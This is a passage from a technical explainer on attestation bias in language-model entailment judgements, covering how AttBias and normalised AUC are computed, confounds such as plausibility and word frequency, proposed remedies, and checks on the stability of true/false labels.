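The choice matters because AttBias depends on how often a model answers "entailment" overall. A model that always or never gives that answer has an AttBias of zero. To make the comparison fairer, researchers could adjust each model's threshold until it answered "entailment" on the same share of random-premise items, say 30%, and then compare the groups. That requires the model's probabilities. Without them, a table of AttBias scores should at least include each model's overall rate of "entailment" answers.

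### From answer letters to normalised AUC

The random-premise test shows when a model wrongly answers "entailment", but it can't show how well the model tells entailments from non-entailments, because every item has the same correct answer. To measure that, McKenna and colleagues compared performance on the consistent and adversarial subsets of the original items. They used a measure based on how the items were ranked, so that the result wouldn't depend on one threshold.

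The ranking uses the score described earlier, which is 0.5 plus half the probability of the model's letter if that letter is A, and 0.5 minus half that probability otherwise. Here are six invented items from a test with two options, ranked by score. The last column shows the precision if that item and every item above it are counted as the model's "entailment" answers.

| Letter | Probability of the letter | Score | Correct answer | Precision down to this item |
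|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.98 | Entailment | 1/1 = 100% |
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | No entailment | 1/2 = 50% |
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | Entailment | 2/3 = 67% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | Entailment | 3/4 = 75% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | No entailment | 3/5 = 60% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | No entailment | 3/6 = 50% |

The model got the fourth item wrong, but it was less sure of that answer than of its other two Bs, so the ranking gives it partial credit. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. Recall rises by a third at each of the three real entailments, so averaging the precision at those three points gives a simple estimate of the area under the curve (AUC), (100 + 67 + 75) / 3, or about 81%.

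Whether 81% is good depends on how many of the items are entailments. Let r be their share. In a random ranking, about r of the items above any threshold will be entailments, so precision stays near r and the area is about r. A perfect ranking has an area of 1. To put chance at 0 and perfection at 1, subtract r and divide by the distance that remains:

normalised AUC = (AUC − r) / (1 − r)

In the invented example r is 0.5, so the normalised AUC is (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 61%. The measure comes from *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, which compared subsets with different shares of entailments. The usual measure at the time counted only the area where precision was above 50%, which favoured subsets with more entailments.

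The formula reproduces the published normalised scores for LLaMA and GPT-3.5, but not quite for PaLM. On the development items, half of which are entailments, LLaMA's AUC was 65.0%, and (65.0 − 50) / 50 gives the 30.0% that McKenna and colleagues report. GPT-3.5's AUC of 74.6% gives the reported 49.2%. PaLM's 80.2% should give 60.4%, but the paper has 60.9%.

The consistent and adversarial subsets show why the correction is necessary. They can be unbalanced even though the full test set is balanced. The figures for GPT-3.5 imply that about three quarters of the hypotheses are attested, in which case roughly 73% of the consistent items are entailments, but only 24% of the adversarial ones are. A model that always answered "entailment" would have an accuracy of 73% on the first subset and 24% on the second, even though its AttBias would be zero. Its normalised AUC would be about 0% on both,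 since it gives no useful ranking.

The measure is less well suited to results below chance. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* assumes that precision rarely falls below r, because that would mean the model's judgements were reversed. But the adversarial subset consists of the items whose labels suggest the wrong answer, so a model that followed its labels closely could rank most of the non-entailments above the entailments. A completely reversed ranking of a large balanced subset would score about −39% under the formula. Software that counts only the area above the chance line would give it 0%, the same as random guessing, so researchers should specify how they treat negative values.

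### What a gap between the subsets proves

A hypothetical model that never uses the premise answers "entailment" on 80% of attested items and 40% of non-attested ones, with the same rates whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. In this example, each subset contains equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments.

On the consistent subset, the entailments are all attested, so the model gets 80% of them right. The non-entailments are all non-attested, and it gets 60% of them right by not answering "entailment". Its accuracy is 70%. On the adversarial subset, the entailments are all non-attested, so it gets only 40% of them right. The non-entailments are all attested, and it gets 20% of them right, so its accuracy is 30%.

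The gap of 40 points equals the model's AttBias, 80 − 40. With balanced subsets this holds in general, including for models that do use the premise. Suppose a second model has the same tendency, but its chance of answering "entailment" rises by 15 points when the premise entails the hypothesis and falls by 15 when it doesn't. It answers "entailment" on 95% of the attested entailments, 65% of the attested non-entailments, 55% of the non-attested entailments and 25% of the non-attested non-entailments. Its accuracy is 85% on the consistent subset and 45% on the adversarial one. The gap is still 40 points, but the average of the two accuracies is 65%, compared with 50% for the first model.

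So the gap measures how strongly a model's answers go with its labels, while the average reflects how much it gets from the premise. A model can have a large gap and still make substantial use of the premise. Similarly, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that earlier NLI models can score well without the premise, but that in practice their predictions still depend on it. Proebsting and Poliak cite this finding as a limit on their own conclusions.

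The calculation uses only the four rates, so it doesn't depend on why the model answers "entailment" more often on attested items. The model might have memorised the hypothesis in training, or it might have the tendency, described earlier, to choose the first option when unsure. Any cause that produced rates of 80% and 40% would produce accuracies of 70% and 30%. Once the difference between the attested and non-attested groups is known, the gap between the subsets therefore adds no evidence for memorisation, although it does show how much the association reduces accuracy.

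### Why random premises leave the cause open

McKenna and colleagues conclude from the random-premise test that memory of training data contributes significantly to how models judge inferences. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism as models using the hypothesis's truth label outside the context as a proxy for whether the premise entails it.

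The recorded label can't cause the inference answer, since the model gives the two answers to separate prompts, so the claim has to be that something in the model produces both. That may be memory of a sentence, but the random-premise test can't distinguish memory from other explanations. The test changes only the premise, so every property of the hypothesis stays the same, including how plausible it sounds and how common its words are.

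A model would probably label the invented statement "A bakery in Ghent owns an oven" true even if it had not seen the statement in training, because bakeries own ovens. If the random premise were "A bakery in Ghent advertised an oven", the model might wrongly answer "entailment" for the same reason. The item would then count as an attested false positive even though the model had no memory of the bakery.

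Plausibility alone could create a large AttBias. Suppose a model answers "entailment" on 70% of plausible hypotheses and 10% of implausible ones, and that its label makes no further difference. If 80% of the attested hypotheses are plausible and 20% of the non-attested ones are, the rates come out as

attested: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58%

non-attested: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22%

The AttBias is 36 points, yet among equally plausible hypotheses there is no gap at all.

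Tests of language models on formal logic give good reason to take this possibility seriously. Researchers use the term "content effects" for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid but easy to accept. The conclusion can seem believable even to a model that has not memorised a sentence about roses. *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes an entry to a 2026 competition on judging such arguments, in which systems needed both high accuracy and a low content effect to score well. The paper's review of earlier work reports the effect across different tasks and model families.

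Another candidate is word frequency. McKenna and colleagues found that models also tend to answer "entailment" when the premise's predicate is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's, as "consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains". This tendency often gives the right answer, because specific terms tend to be rarer than the general terms they entail. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models were right more often on the Levy/Holt items that followed this frequency pattern and wrong more often on items where it was weak or reversed.

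Predicate frequency could contribute to the attestation gap in the random-premise test. A hypothesis with a common, general predicate is more likely to be true, so the model is more likely to label it true. A randomly drawn premise is also more likely to have a rarer predicate than such a hypothesis, which by itself makes the model more likely to answer "entailment". When McKenna and colleagues replaced the entities with placeholders, so that the models labelled very few hypotheses true, the frequency effect became stronger. This shows that frequency can affect the answers when the models can recall little about the hypotheses. To show that attestation has an effect separate from frequency, one would have to compare attested and non-attested hypotheses whose predicates are about equally common.

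The same approach, comparing like with like, would work for plausibility, but that is harder to measure. Ratings from the model under test would be little more than a second attestation label, so the ratings should come from people. Swapping in new entities doesn't separate the two causes either. McKenna and colleagues' example "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" is unlikely to be in any model's training data, but it is also implausible. They also regrouped the items by a majority vote of three models' labels, which helps to rule out the quirks of any one model but not the effect of plausibility, because that will usually influence all three models' labels in the same way.

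Several causes may also act together. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* that newer models are more robust to individual simple biases, but that combinations of them still do significant harm. A study that controlled for frequency in one experiment and plausibility in another might find that each has little effect and wrongly attribute the rest of the bias to memory.

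An experiment could isolate the effect of memory by controlling the model's training text. Researchers could write pairs of equally plausible statements about invented people and places, train a model on one randomly chosen statement from each pair, and then run the random-premise test on both. If the model answered "entailment" more often for the statements it was trained on, the difference would be hard to explain by plausibility or word frequency.

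For many practical purposes the cause doesn't matter. If a company wants a model to answer questions only from its HR rulebook, an answer the rulebook doesn't support is a failure whether the model memorised it or guessed it from what rulebooks usually contain. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Removing documents from the training data might help with memorised statements but would do little about guesses like the one about the bakery's oven.

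### Group sizes and uncertainty intervals

McKenna and colleagues published the sizes of the consistent and adversarial subsets but not those of the attested and non-attested groups, and they gave no uncertainty intervals for the rates. With the group sizes implied by their other figures, an approximate interval is easy to calculate. For rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ items, the standard error of the difference is

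SE = √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂]

For GPT-3.5, the rates are 41.3% of about 1,320 items and 18.8% of about 460, which gives AttBias a standard error of 2.3 points. Its 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 18 to 27 points. The corresponding interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 2.7. The bias is clearly above zero, but a second model with a ratio of 1.9 or 2.0 might not really be less biased.

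The smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. If GPT-3.5 had labelled all but 50 of the hypotheses true and the two rates had stayed the same, the margin of error would have grown from about 4 points to 11. A model that knows a lot and seldom answers "unknown" could easily produce groups this uneven, and readers can't tell whether it did unless they know the group sizes.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but the 1,784 items form 892 pairs, and a model that makes a mistake about ephedrine in one order may well make a related mistake in the other. If the two items in each pair always fell in the same group and got the same answer, the margin would be about 6 points instead of 4. A better method is to resample whole pairs. A computer draws 892 pairs at random, with replacement, recalculates AttBias, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the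 results form the interval. Resampling Levy and Dagan's 573 questions instead would be safer still, because many pairs come from the same question.

Resampling is also the right way to compare two versions of a model, such as before and after training to reduce the bias. Both versions are tested on the same pairs, so each draw should use the same pairs for both and record the change in AttBias. If the two versions label some hypotheses differently, some of the change will come from items that moved between groups. Reporting the result twice, once with each version's own labels and once with the original labels for both, would show how much of the change comes from those moves.

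## What the comparisons have found

McKenna and colleagues ran the random-premise test on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which were leading models in 2023 but are far behind today's. When a model had labelled the hypothesis true, it was more likely to answer "entailment", by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5.

LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained to predict text, while GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from pretraining and that the later training doesn't correct it. The results show that pretraining is enough to produce the bias, but finding out whether instruction training strengthens or weakens it would require testing the same model before and after that training. The researchers could have done this with Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-trained versions of LLaMA, but they dropped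 both after preliminary tests because both did worse than LLaMA-65B.

The same models' results are much more worrying when the original test items are split into consistent and adversarial subsets. The scores below are normalised AUC, where 0% is chance. RTE-1 is an older NLI dataset with longer and more varied sentences.

| Dataset | Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
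| Levy/Holt | LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 57.4 |
| Levy/Holt | GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 74.2 |
| Levy/Holt | PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 47.6 |
| RTE-1 | LLaMA-65B | 62.1 | 37.4 | 24.7 |
| RTE-1 | GPT-3.5 | 84.6 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| RTE-1 | PaLM-540B | 87.1 | 83.4 | 3.7 |

On the Levy/Holt items where the label pointed to the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 ranked entailments above non-entailments only slightly better than chance. GPT-3.5's score of 49.2% on the development items averaged two very different kinds of performance, a difference that can't be seen from the score alone.

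PaLM's ratio on the random-premise test was almost the same as LLaMA's, but its adversarial score was nearly four times as high, probably because PaLM made better use of the premises. The average of the two subset scores is consistent with this, at 55% for PaLM, 48% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for LLaMA.

The drops on RTE-1 are smaller, and PaLM's nearly disappears, even though the labels were no less useful there. Copying PaLM's labels would get 60% of the RTE-1 items right, compared with 56% on Levy/Holt. The drops are probably smaller because RTE-1 is easier to answer from the premise. The directional Levy/Holt items require a model to recognise that owning something doesn't entail buying it, even though the two are closely related, whereas many RTE-1 items don't depend on the direction of an entailment. If so, the damage from attestation bias depends heavily on how hard the inference is, and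 the Levy/Holt figures are close to a worst case.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

McKenna and colleagues' instruction to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed GPT-3.5's bias on the random-premise test. On the original items, the rate of "entailment" answers fell from 77.6% to 74.3% for attested hypotheses and from 63.6% to 57.8% for the others, so the gap between the two groups grew from 14.0 to 16.5 points.

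In one of the prompt's four solved examples, the premise is that Google owns YouTube and the hypothesis is that Google bought YouTube. The answer given is "Neutral", because ownership may come about in other ways. GPT-3.5 therefore had an example of a true hypothesis that the premise doesn't entail, as well as an instruction to disregard truth, but it still favoured the hypotheses it had labelled true. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so this failure is weak evidence about what the same instruction would do now.

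### The GPT-4 check

McKenna and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-4, which was then new. They gave it the original Levy/Holt items without solved examples. Because GPT-4 didn't reveal its probabilities, they couldn't calculate AUC and used the F1 score instead, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 85.1% on the consistent subset and 67.6% on the adversarial one. About half of that 17.5-point drop reflects the smaller share of entailments in the adversarial subset. A rule that always answers "entailment" has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of entailments, so it would have scored 70.3% on the consistent subset and 62.0% on the adversarial one. GPT-4 beat this rule by 14.8 and 5.6 points respectively.

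The more serious problem is that nobody asked GPT-4 whether the hypotheses were true. The researchers formed the subsets from a majority vote of the labels from LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The scores of the always-"entailment" rule give the share of entailments in each subset, and those shares imply that the vote labelled about 55% of the hypotheses true. GPT-3.5 itself labelled about 74% true, by the estimate in the previous section. The vote's labels must therefore have differed from GPT-3.5's on at least about a fifth of the hypotheses, even though GPT-3.5 was one of the three voters. They could easily have differed on as many from the labels GPT-4 would have given.

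The check shows that GPT-4 did worse at judging inferences when the answer went against what three older models affirmed. This might be because GPT-4 affirmed the same statements, because those items are harder for everyone, or because more of them have mistakes in the answer key.

### Using the bias to judge inferences

Liu and colleagues took an unusual approach in 2024. Instead of trying to suppress the bias, they built a procedure that uses it to get better answers. It has four steps:

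1. Identify the type of each entity in the premise, such as "company" or "person".
2. Have the model write new premises with the same predicate and the same types of entity, choosing entities for which the premise is true.
3. Put the same entities into the hypothesis, and ask the model whether each new premise entails its new hypothesis.
4. Average the scores for the new pairs and use the result to judge the original one.

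Take the question of whether "Apple owns Samsung" entails "Apple bought Samsung". The model might produce these replacements:

| New premise | New hypothesis | Is the hypothesis true? |
|---|---|---|
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | Yes |
| Disney owns Pixar | Disney bought Pixar | Yes |
| Toyota owns Lexus | Toyota bought Lexus | No, Toyota created it |
| Amazon owns Kindle | Amazon bought Kindle | No, Amazon created it |

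From owning to buying, even a model that ignores the premises and reports only whether it affirms the hypothesis will now give mixed answers, so the average will be middling. From buying to owning, true premises such as "Disney bought Pixar" nearly always lead to true hypotheses, so the average will be high. The model's knowledge of companies therefore provides evidence about what "own" and "buy" mean.

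The procedure is a kind of induction, and a little algebra shows when it should work. Suppose a model ignores premises and gives an average score of A to hypotheses it affirms and N to the rest. If it affirms a share q of the new hypotheses, then

average score = q × A + (1 − q) × N

For a real entailment with true premises, q should be close to 1 and the average close to A. For a non-entailment, the average is lower than A by (1 − q) × (A − N). With A = 0.8, N = 0.3 and q = 0.5, as in the table, the average is 0.55, which is easily distinguished from 0.8. If the model had generated only famous takeovers, q might have been 0.9 and the average 0.75. The method therefore depends on the model generating counterexamples, but the examples of company ownership it generates most readily may well be famous takeovers.

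The algebra also shows that a model with no attestation bias (A = N) would gain nothing from this mechanism. It might still gain a little from averaging several answers.

Liu and colleagues report that the procedure improved overall performance on directional entailment and substantially reduced the effect of the bias, but didn't eliminate the gap between the consistent and adversarial subsets. Poor replacements may cause some of the remaining gap, since if a model wrongly believes a new premise is true, the error affects the average. The procedure also takes many queries to answer one question. It only makes sense where the entities are irrelevant to the inference, so it couldn't be used to check what a company's HR rulebook implies about parental leave by substituting other companies' rules.

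It isn't certain what the gap in this study measures. The main text doesn't give the wording of an attestation prompt, and it reports the same split for two models, 956 consistent items and 828 adversarial ones. Two models would be unlikely to produce identical totals if each had labelled the hypotheses itself, so at least one was probably tested on groups based on another model's labels, as GPT-4 was. LLaMA-65B's labels produced almost the same split in 2023, 955 and 829, so Liu and colleagues may have reused older labels, though similar totals don't prove it.

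### Training on counterfactual inferences

Cheng and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training the model on examples made from entailment graphs, which are networks that link each predicate to those it entails. Software builds these graphs from large collections of text, so people don't have to label the examples. The examples are counterfactual but logically valid inferences like "If Apple bought Samsung, then Apple owns Samsung." A model that answers by recalling facts about Apple and Samsung will get this wrong, so training should push the model to use the relation between buying and owning.

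They then calculated AttBias on random-premise versions of NLI datasets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuning significantly reduced the false "entailment" answers that they attribute to the bias. The tuned models also did better on the original datasets and on versions with randomly chosen entities, so the models hadn't just learned to answer "entailment" less often.

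Cheng and colleagues don't say in the first version of their paper whether they collected the attestation labels again after the fine-tuning, and the interpretation of the lower AttBias depends on whether they did. The training questions and the attestation questions both end with "Is that true or false?" Fine-tuning trains the model to answer this question without regard to whether the conclusion is true. If it does the same when given a hypothesis alone, its labels will become less accurate. It may also stop answering "unknown", which was never an option in training.

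Less accurate labels can make the bias appear to shrink when nothing about the model's reasoning has changed. Imagine 1,000 attested and 1,000 non-attested items, with "entailment" rates of 40% and 20%. Now suppose the fine-tuning leaves every inference answer as it was but reverses a random fifth of the labels in each group. The new attested group contains 800 of the old attested items and 200 of the others, and its rate is

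(800 × 40% + 200 × 20%) / 1,000 = 36%

The same calculation gives the new non-attested group a rate of 24%, and AttBias has dropped from 20 points to 12. In general, if the groups are equal in size and a share f of each, chosen at random, moves to the other, AttBias is multiplied by 1 − 2f.

Keeping the old labels avoids this problem but has a smaller one, which is that they describe what the model affirmed before it was tuned. Fine-tuning on invented company takeovers probably doesn't erase much knowledge, so the old labels seem the better choice if only one set is available. Publishing the share of labels that changed would show whether the choice matters.

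### A side effect of the training

The counterfactual training seems to have encouraged another shortcut. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, which shares three authors with Cheng and colleagues' paper, tested models tuned on the same kind of data. It split the Levy/Holt items by whether they follow the usual frequency pattern, in which an entailed hypothesis has a more common predicate than its premise. Its AUC scores are not normalised.

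| Model | Follows the pattern: before → after | Goes against it: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on items that follow the pattern. Mistral gained 18 points on those and less than 2 on the rest, and two of the four models got slightly worse at items that go against it. The models could easily have learned the pattern from the training data. In its entailments, the hypothesis's predicates were on average 5.8 times as common as the premise's, and in its non-entailments the premise's were 3.3 times as common as the hypothesis's. The ratio for entailments in Levy/Holt is only 2.4.

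So a good part of the better inference scores probably came from learning that entailments run from rare words to common ones. The reduction in AttBias may still be real. Reliance on word frequency could add to AttBias, as the previous section explained. If the labels stayed the same, AttBias fell even though one of its possible causes had become stronger, so something else must have improved enough to outweigh that.

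### Related evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have used attestation labels to measure attestation bias in a model released in 2026. The test would take little compute, since it needs only one label and one inference answer for each of 1,784 short items.

Research on content effects, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, comes closest to filling the gap. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) wrote 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) about familiar categories and asked ten open models whether each was valid. Half the syllogisms had true conclusions ("Some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("Some dogs are cats").

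Their accuracy figures can be turned into something very like AttBias. On an invalid argument the only possible mistake is to call it valid, just as the only possible mistake on a random-premise item is to answer "entailment". Here is how often two of the models made that mistake:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | True conclusion | False conclusion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 32.5% | 2.0% | 30.5 |
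| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 13.4% | 0.0% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 9.2% | 2.9% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.8 |

Reasoning before answering cut the difference by more than half in one model and nearly removed it in the other. Across all ten models, Bertolazzi and colleagues found significantly smaller content effects with reasoning than without it.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B rejected 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions, compared with under 3% of those with true ones. The random-premise test would miss this weakness because all its items are non-entailments. A model like this could therefore have a low AttBias and still regularly reject valid arguments because it treats their conclusions as false. The consistent and adversarial subsets would detect this.

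These groups are based on whether a conclusion is actually true, not on what the model answers. The two should differ very little for conclusions about dogs and cats, but they could differ a lot for the obscure hypotheses in Levy/Holt. Bertolazzi and colleagues did ask the models to classify the conclusions as true or false, which is nearly an attestation question, but they used the answers to study the models' internal activations.

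Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and believability agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. Twelve of the models did better when the two agreed, by as much as 46.9 points. The average gap was 10.8 points, but for the best models it was under 2. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues grouped the conclusions of these with the unbelievable ones, although a model can't find a claim unbelievable when its terms are made-up words. This grouping resembles the merging of "unknown" with "false" in attestation studies, and it makes the exact size of the gap hard to interpret.

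Newer studies test models on texts that contradict what they have learned. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered facts in database tables and asked models questions about them. Models could often read a single altered value correctly, but they were more likely to fall back on real-world facts as the questions required more steps. In many of the answers that changed, models began to use general knowledge to justify the answer in their written explanations. Stronger models also did worse on the altered tables than on the originals, but by a smaller margin. The effect of adding steps fits the contrast between RTE-1 and Levy/Holt in 2023, where prior knowledge hurt performance most on the harder inferences.

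*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when given evidence against it. It found a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The good result for one apparent exception, a Gemma 4 model, was due to the order of the questions.

Models can also make the opposite error to attestation bias, trusting a text when they should rely on their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Sun and coauthors in which GPT-5.2 was given plausible but conflicting text alongside questions it should have answered from its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. The same review contrasts two older results. Models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the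 passage 96% of the time when it argued fluently for the wrong answer. The premises in Levy/Holt are single bare sentences, which give a model little reason to set aside what it remembers. Even an up-to-date AttBias score might therefore overstate attestation bias in a model working from a long, well-written document.

Content can affect reasoning even when the answer doesn't depend on a remembered fact. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenarios. Both groups were better at working out where Chicago is after a person turns around than where a painting is, although turning around moves neither. GPT-5.2 got 87% of the items right, and the human participants got 71%. No model could have memorised where an imaginary person stands in relation to a painting, so this kind of difference must come from how familiar the situation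 is, and an attestation label wouldn't detect it.

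## Checking that the labels are stable

The comparisons in the last two sections use one answer to one prompt for each hypothesis. If reordering the options would have changed many of a model's labels, its attested and non-attested groups would have contained different hypotheses, and its AttBias might have been different too. A stability check involves asking the model about the same hypotheses again and changing only the form of the question.

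### Five ways to vary the question

The wording of the hypothesis must stay the same. "Ephedrine is commonly used in medicine" is a slightly different claim from "ephedrine is widely used in medicine", and a model may reasonably label them differently. Negating the hypothesis tests logical consistency instead. That leaves five things to change.

| Feature | Example of a change | What a flipped label suggests |
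|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Sample ten answers to the same prompt | Two answers have similar probabilities |
| Instruction | "Is that true or false?" becomes "Is this statement true, false or unknown?" | The label depends on the wording |
| Order of options | Use all six orders of True, Unknown and False | The model favours a position or a letter |
| Solved examples | Replace Google, Bengio and the sunrise with other cases | The examples shift what counts as "unknown" |
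| Answer symbols | A, B and C become 1, 2 and 3 | The model favours a symbol |

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly shows how much the labels vary when the wording doesn't change. *CLEV* (2025) had a GPT model judge 100 answers to factual questions five times each. The true/false verdicts were identical every time, though the explanations often changed. A model could easily pass this test and fail the others, since the prompt is the same in every run. The temperature, which controls how random the samples are, should also stay the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models through 168,000 trials of telling facts from errors and found that temperature affected both their accuracy and how readily they committed to an answer.

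Reordering the options normally changes their letters too, so moving "True" from first place to last also changes its letter from A to C. To tell whether a model is biased toward the first option or toward the letter A, a researcher needs some prompts with the letters out of sequence, such as C) True, A) Unknown, B) False. The solved examples must follow the same layout as the final question.

The order of the solved examples affects the labels, as does their content. Work from 2021, which *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reviews, found that models tend to give the label that appears most often in the examples and the one that appears last. In the 2023 prompt, the last answer before the hypothesis is always "False".

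These checks take little compute. The original prompt, five more orders, three paraphrases, three sets of examples and two sets of symbols make 14 prompts, or about 25,000 one-letter answers for the 1,784 Levy/Holt test items. Combining every order with every paraphrase, set of examples and set of symbols would require over 500,000 answers, so a researcher might do that only for a sample.

### Counting the flips

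Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 hypotheses twice, first with the options in the order True, Unknown, False and then in reverse.

| Label in the first order | True when reversed | Unknown when reversed | False when reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 66 | 6 | 2 | 74 |
| Unknown | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| False | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 16 | 10 | 100 |

The labels match for 66 + 8 + 7 = 81 hypotheses, so 19% flip. But a model that says "true" three quarters of the time will often match itself by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

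kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.74² + 0.16² + 0.10² = 0.583, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583), or 0.54. A kappa of 0 means the agreement is what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some labels also change much more often than others. Only 11% of the "true" labels change, compared with 30% of the "false" labels and half of the "unknown" ones. For AttBias, only changes into or out of "true" matter. Eight hypotheses leave the attested group and eight others join it, so the share that the model calls true stays at 74%. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss that 31% of the non-attested group had moved into the attested group.

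Equal numbers of flips in each direction suggest close decisions rather than a preference for the first option. If 15 hypotheses had left the attested group when "True" moved to last place and only one had joined it, that would strongly suggest a preference for the first option.

With more than two versions of the prompt, a researcher can average kappa over all pairs of versions and also report the share of hypotheses that get the same label every time. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of fact-checking, reports such a share for three runs. This share can't rise as versions are added, so it should be reported with the number of versions.

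It is best to fix a rule for unstable hypotheses before looking at the inference answers. For example, a hypothesis could count as attested if the model labels it true in at least 12 of 14 versions, as non-attested if it does so in at most two, and as unstable otherwise. Dropping the unstable ones without saying so can make the bias look larger. Suppose there are 600 stably attested hypotheses, 200 unstable ones and 200 stably non-attested ones, with "entailment" rates of 45%, 30% and 15%. The gap between the attested and non-attested groups is 30 points if the unstable hypotheses are left out, and 23 points if they are divided equally between the two groups. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of items, so it makes sense to report all three rates.

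A stable label can still be wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in many variants, including reordered options, new option labels and paraphrases. Sixty percent of the models' wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants. A stability check detects labels that depend on the prompt, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

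### Measurements on true/false judgements

Nobody seems to have published flip rates for the attestation prompt. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closest in format. It gave three small models 1,218 statements about where things are in an image, about half of them true, and then swapped the meanings of A and B.

| Model | Answers "true" when A means true | Answers "true" when B means true |
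|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74% | 98.5% |
| Idefics2-8B | 62% | 57% |

LLaVA-NeXT mostly chose A, whatever A stood for, and only 36% of its answers kept their meaning when the options were swapped. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the word "true", whichever option it was. Idefics2's answers kept their meaning 93% of the time. Models of similar size can behave very differently on the same items, so we can infer little about one model from a check on another. These percentages may not apply to statements that a model judges from memory.

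In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models on yes/no questions, including some that are close to attestation, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The right answer was "yes" half the time, but the models leaned moderately towards "no". On these everyday-property questions, Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training gave its more frequent answer 68.5% of the time, while the instruction-trained version was almost balanced, at 53.6%. This is encouraging for work on current chat models, although the study included no model above 70 billion parameters.

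Bhatt and Ivanova also correct for the model's lean toward particular answers. They average the log-probability of each answer over 100 questions with balanced correct answers, then subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on each remaining question. This raised the first Llama model's accuracy on the property questions from 79% to 87%. But when they applied a correction from one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. A balanced set would also be hard to build for attestation labels, because there is no answer key for "unknown".

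*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared models on a question much like the attestation one, with the answers "true", "false" and "no verdict". The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until its output had the right format. The Llama prompt, unlike the GPT one, mentioned the models' "pretraining knowledge about the world". That phrase could easily make a model more likely to give a verdict, so a difference between the two families might come from the models or the prompts. Using the same set of prompts for every model avoids this problem, even if some models follow the format less closely.

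### Measurements on other tasks

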